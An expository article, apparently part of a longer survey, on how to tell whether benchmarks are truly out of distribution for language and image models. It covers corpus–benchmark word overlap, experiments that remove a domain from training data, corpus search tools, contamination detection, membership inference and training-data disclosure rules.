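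The rewriting can also change the correct answer. One original sentence calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". In the stronger Shakespearean version, the film is "a soberly sad look on young women", which sounds less like praise. The milder Romantic version breaks off before giving any opinion. If a model labels either rewritten version negative, the rewriting may be the cause.

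### Assuming that a test is out of distribution

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that two datasets are out of distribution for the models tested, Mistral's Mixtral and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. One is a set of 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart, and the other is 100 medical diagnosis cases from DDXPlus. The researchers thought product reviews were likely to be underrepresented in the training data and medical cases were far from general-purpose text.

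The study tested whether robustness to altered inputs correlates with robustness to shift. The correlation was about zero for the smaller Llama model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. But product reviews are common on the web, and if the models were trained on many of them, the Flipkart correlations compare robustness to altered inputs with performance on an ordinary task, not with robustness to shift. The accuracy figures are still valid for the two datasets. Stating the assumption that these datasets are out of distribution is better than leaving it implicit, because readers can then judge it.

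### Measuring the distance between a corpus and a benchmark

Researchers who train their own models can measure how close a benchmark is to the pretraining corpus. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, did this by comparing word frequencies. They pretrained models with about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters on samples of 8.5, 26 or 60 billion tokens, then tested them on ten benchmarks without giving examples in the prompt. They drew the samples from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4, which are large collections of filtered web text, and used a fourth corpus, OpenWebText, only for the smallest models.

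Their measure is called unigram cross-entropy. Let P_eval(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P_pre(w) the share of the corpus's words that are w. Then

H(P_eval, P_pre) = −Σ P_eval(w) log P_pre(w)

The sum runs over all words. The cross-entropy is low when words common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. For example, suppose a benchmark contains only the words "the" and "energy", in equal numbers. In one corpus, "the" makes up 1/16 of all words and "energy" 1/1,024. With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. In another corpus, where "the" is equally common but "energy" is four times rarer, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.

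Chung and Kim split the text at spaces and add one to every word count so that a word missing from the corpus doesn't make the result infinite. The measure ignores word order. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of word frequencies, plus a number that depends only on the benchmark. It can therefore rank corpora by their closeness to one benchmark, but can't show which of two benchmarks is more out of distribution.

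ARC Easy consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The results below for these two benchmarks are from models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens.

| Pretraining corpus | ARC Easy: cross-entropy | ARC Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.9% | 11.20 | 40.2% |
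| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.2% | 11.06 | 40.8% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.6% | 11.04 | 41.3% |

FineWeb-Edu was closest to ARC Easy and gave the highest score, while C4 was farthest and gave the lowest. On HellaSwag, the order of the corpora by closeness reversed, and so did the order of the scores. If one corpus were better overall, the scores would not have reversed. In the largest models, the order of the three corpora by cross-entropy matched the order of the scores on all ten benchmarks.

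The differences between corpora were also stable across samples. Chung and Kim drew five separate samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of the three main corpora and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each sample. Average accuracy on ARC Easy was 56.4% for FineWeb-Edu, 50.8% for DCLM and 46.4% for C4, and the standard deviation between samples was less than one point.

### How far the word-overlap result goes

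The ten matching orders are weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be, because the benchmarks fall into three sets that each share an order. Five benchmarks of school or academic knowledge all rank the corpora in the same order as ARC Easy. HellaSwag and one other share the reverse order, and the remaining three share a third order. If we count each set once, the probability of matching all three orders by chance is (1/6)³, or 1 in 216. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the matches, but the result depends on only three corpora.

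Cross-entropy predicted the order of the scores much better than the size of the differences between them. On ARC Easy, moving from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM raised cross-entropy by about 0.35 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Moving from DCLM to C4 raised cross-entropy by only 0.10 but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Something other than word frequency must account for part of the differences in accuracy.

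Topic is one possible explanation. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it probably contains more of the science that ARC Easy covers, as well as more of the words in its questions. Text quality could matter too, although the HellaSwag results are evidence against quality being the only explanation. Someone could separate the effects of word frequency and topic by changing how often the benchmark's words appear in a corpus without adding relevant facts. Chung and Kim suggest adding synthetic text that contains the benchmark's rare words, but they didn't run this experiment.

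When Chung and Kim trained the smallest models on 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 8.5 billion, accuracy on ARC Easy rose from 57.0% to 62.4%, although cross-entropy stayed at 11.19. They attribute the gain to more exposure to the benchmark's words, but it could equally be the general benefit of more training.

One exception was BLiMP, where the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. Training on DCLM, the closest corpus, gave a score of only 61.0%, while training on FineWeb-Edu, the farthest, gave 80.9%. Cross-entropy also failed to predict results across languages. On MMLU, the models scored between about 23% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the order of the corpora there means little. All the models are small by current standards, and the relationship may be different in much larger ones.

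Chung and Kim conclude that many standard benchmarks are only weakly out of distribution, but their results show only that scores tend to be higher when a benchmark is closer to the training corpus. ARC Easy scores differed by 11 points across the three corpora. The gap should have been smaller if all three had represented the benchmark equally well, so it is evidence that distance from the training data can still lower a score.

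The study found that more than 99.8% of the words in the ten benchmarks appeared at least once in each corpus, but the corpora differed in how common those words were. In the mixture model's terms, this looks more like subpopulation shift than domain generalization. The comparison is only approximate, because a corpus can contain the words in a question without the facts or reasoning needed to answer it.

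### Removing a whole style from the training data

Removing a domain from the training data and training the model again tests how it would have done without the overlap, which measuring overlap can't show. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for images with CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP models recognize objects in drawings and paintings far better than earlier models trained on photographs, and many researchers had taken this as evidence that CLIP models generalize to new styles.

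An earlier study had already removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call such near-copies "sample contamination" and distinguish them from "domain contamination", in which the training data contains other images in the same style as the test images. For instance, the training data may contain no copy of a test sketch of a dog but millions of other sketches. After the earlier study's filtering, at least 6.4% of the training images were still drawings, paintings or similar "renditions".

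They separated the styles in three steps:

1. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a large web collection, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions have simplified or flat texture.
2. They trained classifiers to recognize each style and set them so strictly that 98% of the images selected for a style were correct on validation data.
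3. They applied the classifiers to about 200 million images. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they left out the rest.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on photographs and renditions. They had also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
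|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the model hadn't become worse in general. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions was enough to restore the accuracy (second row). So the drop doesn't seem to come from the strict classifiers, which discarded most of the collection and could have made the natural images less varied than a random sample.

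On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales. The model trained only on natural images also had much lower effective robustness on renditions, but not on other photographs.

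Some generalization remained, since 17.8% is far above guessing. The true accuracy on a completely unseen style may be lower, because 2% of 57 million is more than a million misclassified images, some of which could have been renditions.

The experiment used images, and it would be hard to run one as large on text. Text domains can also be harder to separate than photographs and drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think the method would work for other domains if people can label a small dataset by domain. For a language model, that might mean removing all product reviews from a corpus, training a new model on the rest, and measuring how much worse it is at classifying reviews than a model trained on the full corpus.

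### Small training sets with known contents

Researchers can also train a model on a small dataset that lacks what they want to test. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, acknowledge that truly out-of-distribution tests are hard to define for language models pretrained on massive datasets. They therefore trained a 25-million-parameter model on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain essentially no typos, so a story with typos is almost certainly new to the model. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo changes a single character without changing how the rest of the word is split into tokens.

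Suresh and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which represents this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. In one layer, nearly 30% more features were active when every word had a typo than when the text was clean.

They also designed a score for how unusual an input is:

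F(x) = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the model's internal activity x, and s is the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples on which it is active. Rarer features get larger weights. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of training examples has a weight of about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

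With the small model, researchers can check that the method responds to text that really is new. Applying it to a large model is less straightforward. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used an autoencoder trained on the model's activity during a million chatbot conversations. Extra active features then show that a prompt is unusual compared with those conversations, but it may not be unusual compared with Llama's pretraining corpus.

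Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. They describe these questions as out of distribution. But typos are common in web text, so the models' training data probably contained many of them. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a test is new to a model.

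*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses artificial tasks, which allow finer distinctions. One transformation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test is in-distribution if it uses the same sequence of transformations as training, partially out-of-distribution if only part of the sequence appeared in training, and fully out-of-distribution if none of it did. These labels are reliable because the researchers know every training example. But results from small models and artificial tasks may not hold for large models trained on varied text.

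### Whether the reason for success matters

A model's user may not care whether it generalizes to new domains or was trained on enough of them. For classifying drawings, a model that is right 40% of the time because it was trained on drawings is more useful than one that is right 18% of the time without that training. Broad training data is a legitimate way to make a model reliable, and it can also be efficient. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

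This argument applies to domain contamination but not to copies of the test itself. If a model does well on product reviews because it was trained on millions of others, it should also do well on a user's own reviews. But if it has memorized the test reviews and their answers, it can score well without any benefit to the user.

The reason for a model's success matters when the user's data comes from a domain that the training data lacks, such as a company's internal records or slang that appeared after training. For a new visual style, the 17.8% would be a better guide to CLIP's accuracy than the 40%. The reason also affects how a developer should respond to a failure. If training data coverage explains most of a model's robustness, collecting examples from the missing domain is more likely to help than a new training method. This fits the results in WILDS, where robust training methods did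 poorly on unseen domains.

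## How to find out what a model was trained on

The experiment on photographs and drawings was possible because the researchers could inspect and sort the training images. People who test language models often have less access. Some can search the whole training corpus, but others can only query the model or read what its developer has published about the data.

### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish all the text they trained on. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, which is why many studies of training data use those models.

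A tester who has the training text still needs special software to search it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching text and applied them to ten large corpora. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. If a group's documents appear many times, that group has more weight in training than its number of distinct documents suggests.

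Searching trillions of words from start to finish would take too long, so newer tools sort the text in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that follows it. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the list is:

| Place in the list | Position in the corpus | Text from that position onwards |
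|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word 6 | be |
| 2 | Word 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | Word 4 | not to be |
| 4 | Word 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | Word 5 | to be |
| 6 | Word 1 | to be or not to be |

All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "to be", the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are in places 5 and 6, so the count is two. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, so finding either entry takes about 40 comparisons in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram counts a phrase in a corpus of that size in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

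The index takes up 3.5 times as much storage as the tokenized text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 0.44 times the size of the raw text, which made searches slower. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text and other corpora.

Dividing a phrase's count by the size of the corpus gives its rate. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) did this for The Pile and Dolma, another open corpus. It cautions that the indexed version of Dolma only approximates the mixture used to train OLMo 2. Counts can also differ from what a model processed during training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often pairs of terms appeared together in OLMo's actual training batches. Counts based on whole documents were very close to the batch counts but slightly too high, since two terms in one long document may fall in different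 training sequences.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds long passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. They warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer.

### What exact search misses

Xu and colleagues checked benchmarks for contamination by splitting each test example into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculating the share that appeared in the corpus. They called an example "clean" if the share was below 20% and "dirty" if it was at least 80%. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 had non-trivial contamination, with up to 40% of examples dirty in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For tests of this kind, they searched for the passage that the model has to read, so a match doesn't show that the corpus also contains the question or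 the answer.

Exact search can miss a test question that appears in the training data with slightly different wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that also accepts words with similar meanings, as well as added or missing words. Among 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact search flagged 338. The softer search flagged another 36, and manual inspection confirmed 29 of these as real matches. In one case, the test problem was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The tool compares individual words, so it still can't match "U.S." with "United States".

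Similarly, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to identify the source of longer code snippets with renamed variables, because each new name breaks up the matching text.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for the text closest in meaning to each question, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches posed the same problem. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder test. No standard method for removing contamination caught more than 6.5% of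 the duplicates.

These percentages depend on how often the judge is wrong. On a sample labelled by hand, it accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated matches for almost every problem. Spiesberger and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce such errors. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and the search left out most of the pretraining data.

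The same researchers tested whether such duplicates matter by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half left out of training. Training on text that was only similar barely changed accuracy. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate in Olmo's own data, accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Removing the exact test questions from a corpus is therefore not enough to make a benchmark new to a model.

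A search for shared words will miss a benchmark question that appears in the training data only in translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models trained on Arabic versions of benchmark questions all improved on the original English questions in MMLU.

### Labels for the corpus

A text search can find a phrase in a training corpus, but the texts in a group, such as product reviews or writing in a dialect, don't all contain the same phrase. To measure a group's share of the corpus, a tester needs group labels for the training text as well as the test examples.

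In older corpora such as The Pile, source names can serve as group labels. But *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo et al., 2025) points out that newer corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM come entirely from one web crawl, with no summary of their contents. Website names are too numerous to use as labels, since a sample of 200 billion tokens contained about 14.7 million websites.

Wettig and colleagues created two sets of 24 labels, one for a page's topic and one for its format, such as "news article" or "personal blog". A large Llama model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained two small classifiers to imitate it and label the rest. Topic and format labels overlap little, so they can be combined into 576 groups. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the topic labels to divide 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics, each with 20 levels of quality.

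*Paloma* (2023) measures language models' perplexity on 546 domains from 16 sources. It found that models pretrained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, fit some domains much less consistently than others. High perplexity can suggest that a domain was rare in the training data, but it doesn't measure the domain's share of that data.

As with labels on test examples, classifier errors matter most for rare groups. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) reports that news makes up 18.7% of the model's pretraining corpus, based on a classifier with 78% validation accuracy, and calls its shares approximate. Such a classifier may be good enough for a category as large as news. Suppose, however, that a group makes up 0.1% of documents, and a classifier recognizes 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of all other documents. It will flag

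0.1% × 0.8 + 99.9% × 0.01 = 1.08%

of the corpus, about 11 times the group's true share. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this, but a small mistake in the 1% figure would change the answer greatly.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to measure the share of African American English in 12 open corpora. It flagged 0.12% of documents in Dolma, 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Three native speakers then checked flagged texts from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. The rate was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. If the same range applied to Dolma, and the classifier had missed nothing, the true share there would be about 0.03% to 0.05%.

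### Comparing a group's accuracy with its share

With these labels, a tester could check whether a model does worse on groups that were rare in training:

1. Define the group by a rule that works for both training documents and test examples.
2. Draw a random sample of training documents after all filtering and check the labels by hand where possible. If the group's true share is 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 documents will contain about 100 members, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.02 percentage points.
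3. Convert the share of documents to a share of tokens, because some groups write shorter texts than others.
4. Adjust for how often the developer used each source, using the sampling weights that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of data mixing. If a source with 1% of the tokens is used three times and everything else once, its share of training is 3/102, or 2.9%.
5. Measure accuracy on each group and compare it with the group's share.

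Filtering matters in the second step because it can remove more text from some groups than from others. Documents flagged as African American English made up 0.11% of a version of C4 filtered without a list of blocked words and 0.07% of the version filtered with it. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 quality filters, and most were more likely to keep text in mainstream white English than in African American English.

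Differences in difficulty can still affect the fifth step. If a model has 60% accuracy on a group that makes up 0.1% of its training text and 80% on everything else, the group's examples may simply be harder. It helps to compare the model with a similar one trained on a different corpus. If the group makes up 1% of the second corpus, and the second model has 70% accuracy on the group and 81% on everything else, its accuracy is 10 points higher on the group but only 1 point higher elsewhere. About 9 points are then associated with the larger share. The two corpora may differ in other ways, though, so the strongest test is still to change only the group's share, as in the experiment on photographs and drawings.

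A small percentage of the training data can still be a lot of text. In OLMo 2's training data, 0.1% is about 4.6 billion tokens, seven times the size of the entire TinyStories training set used in the experiment on typos. A tester should therefore report the number of tokens as well as the percentage.

### Testing membership through the model

A tester who doesn't have the training corpus can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text, which is called membership inference. Most methods calculate a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. The tester needs these probabilities to use such methods, and some commercial services don't provide them.

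*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It compared texts from the training data with texts from the same sources that OLMo 2 had not been trained on. The two sets were similar in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best methods had an average AUC of only 0.68, meaning they ranked a training text above an outside text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

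One of the best and simplest methods divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after file compression, to correct for repetitive text being easy to predict. Its average AUC was 0.59 for pretraining data, 0.78 for mid-training data (a smaller, more selective set used after the main pretraining) and 0.67 for post-training data. Most of the difference between stages arose because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other types of text.

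The two sets of texts must be similar. Several older benchmarks compared Wikipedia or forum text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a method could do well on them by recognizing newer text, even if it could not detect what the model had seen. When the researchers deliberately made the two sets different, AUCs for the same models changed by up to 0.42.

This makes membership inference hard to use for groups. Averaging over many texts would reduce the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.68 means that the average scores of the two sets differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which should be clearly visible with 100 texts in each. But the tester would need similar texts from the same group that were definitely not in the training data. Without them, a dialect that the model predicts poorly would look as if it had been left out of training. Even a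 reliable positive result would show only that the training data included those particular texts, not how common the group was in it.

Contamination tests apply similar ideas to a whole benchmark. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried such tests on two models deliberately trained on test questions. One test, based on the probabilities the models gave to the questions, clearly detected the contamination for MathQA but missed it for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Another detected training on the original questions but not on translations of them. A negative or inconclusive result, like most of Boglioni and colleagues' results, is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the benchmark.

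### Test data from after training

Even without access to the training data, a tester can avoid contamination by using examples written after the developer released the model. The release date is a safer limit than the developer's stated training cutoff, which can be imprecise. The tester also has to make sure that the examples don't repeat older material and that the model can't look up the answers online.

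New examples can still come from a familiar domain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, showed this with models that forecast series of numbers instead of text. They tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pretrained models, on 2026 data from after every model's release, so none of the models could have seen the test data. The largest gain for pretrained models was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one, a TimesFM model, had 28% lower error than the best classical method. Its developers had described Wikipedia page views as the bulk of the pretraining data for the TimesFM family.

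The researchers compared TimesFM with Chronos, another family of pretrained models, on the same series to separate familiarity from difficulty. On average, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places higher than Chronos models for Wikipedia and 0.09 places higher for everything else. Familiarity with Wikipedia data would explain this, but the TimesFM design might also be better suited to sudden spikes in traffic. The study covers only a few domains, so it's better evidence that familiarity can persist across a change of date than of how much familiarity usually matters.

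The same reasoning applies to text. A current language model won't have seen film reviews written next month, but it will have seen other film reviews.

### Inferring a closed model's data from open models

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to show that a test is out of distribution even for closed models. Their benchmark has about 40,000 questions on whether an image contains a particular object. The researchers chose objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual appearance. Their argument has three steps:

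1. For open models, they measured how many image–text pairs of this kind appeared in the training data. They counted the pairs as out of distribution for a model if the upper confidence limit on the overlap was at most 5%. This was true for 49 of 50 models, which gives a lower confidence limit of about 89% for the share of all comparable models.
2. They used a statistical test to show that these pairs had nearly the same distribution as the benchmark itself.
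3. For closed models, they measured how much accuracy fell between ordinary and out-of-distribution examples. The drops were within the range for open models, so they concluded that the benchmark is out of distribution for closed models too.

The first step treats the 50 models as independent draws from a population that includes the closed ones. But open models often share training datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent cases. Closed models may also have much larger or different training sets.

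The third step is the least convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26% lower on the hardest examples than on ordinary ones, but a small object in the background is hard to see whatever a model was trained on. The researchers also chose these hard examples partly because two other image models gave them low scores, so we should expect them to be difficult.

Another approach is to infer the mix of training data from what a model writes when given almost no prompt. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) classified such text as web, code, academic, books or reference, and compared the proportions with those in the training data, using models trained on three open corpora. This could give a rough idea of the mix for a closed model if its output still reflects its pretraining. That may not be true of chat models, since later training changes how they write. The five categories are also too broad to identify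 a group that makes up 0.1% of the text.

### What developers have to disclose

The other option is for developers to describe their data. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that the detailed composition of large corpora is still usually unpublished. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers out of 100, the average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

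The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers give the amount of data in broad ranges, name the main public datasets, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text. Large companies must list the top 10% of websites by amount of text scraped. The template also has sections for user data and synthetic data (text generated by AI models).

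California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. It must cover the sources or owners, the types of data, the number of data points (which can be given in general ranges), and when the data was collected. Developers must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information and whether they used synthetic data.

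Neither summary is detailed enough to calculate a group's share. A list of websites can show that a domain was present in training, which rules out a claim that the domain is entirely new to the model. But it doesn't give the amount of text from each site, or label that text by topic, dialect or the people it mentions. In C4, even the most common website supplied less than 0.05% of the pages, so readers learn little about the whole dataset from knowing its top few sites.

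### Reasons for withholding the data

Developers have several reasons to keep their data private. A good mixture of sources is a competitive advantage because it can improve a model without extra computing power. A detailed list of sources could help the plaintiffs in ongoing copyright lawsuits. Releasing a corpus can also expose personal information, which Elazar and colleagues found in the corpora they examined. The OLMoTrace researchers acknowledge that their tool makes private, copyrighted and toxic text easier to find.

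One argument for releasing training data is that outsiders can find mistakes that developers miss. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed the error. If the data had been private, other researchers would probably have trusted the score.

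Measuring robustness doesn't require the full training text. A developer could run a public classifier on its private corpus and publish each group's share and number of tokens, along with the classifier's error rates. These totals would reveal no individual document, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them. Developers could still object that a detailed breakdown by source would help competitors, but that objection seems much weaker for a dialect's share of the corpus. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures unless an independent auditor could check them.

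### Later training stages and synthetic data

The pretraining corpus makes up nearly all of a model's training text, but the small remainder, which developers use in post-training to teach the model to follow instructions, can have a large effect on test scores. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, post-training data was 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03%. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about a group's share of the post-training data from its share of the total. A useful disclosure would give separate figures for each stage.

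Synthetic data is harder to describe because the label "synthetic" doesn't indicate its topic or style, and the data may contain reworded benchmark questions that its developer never saw. Classifiers can label its topic as they do for other text. But a language model's imitation of a dialect may differ from how people speak it, so developers should count synthetic text separately when they report a group's share.
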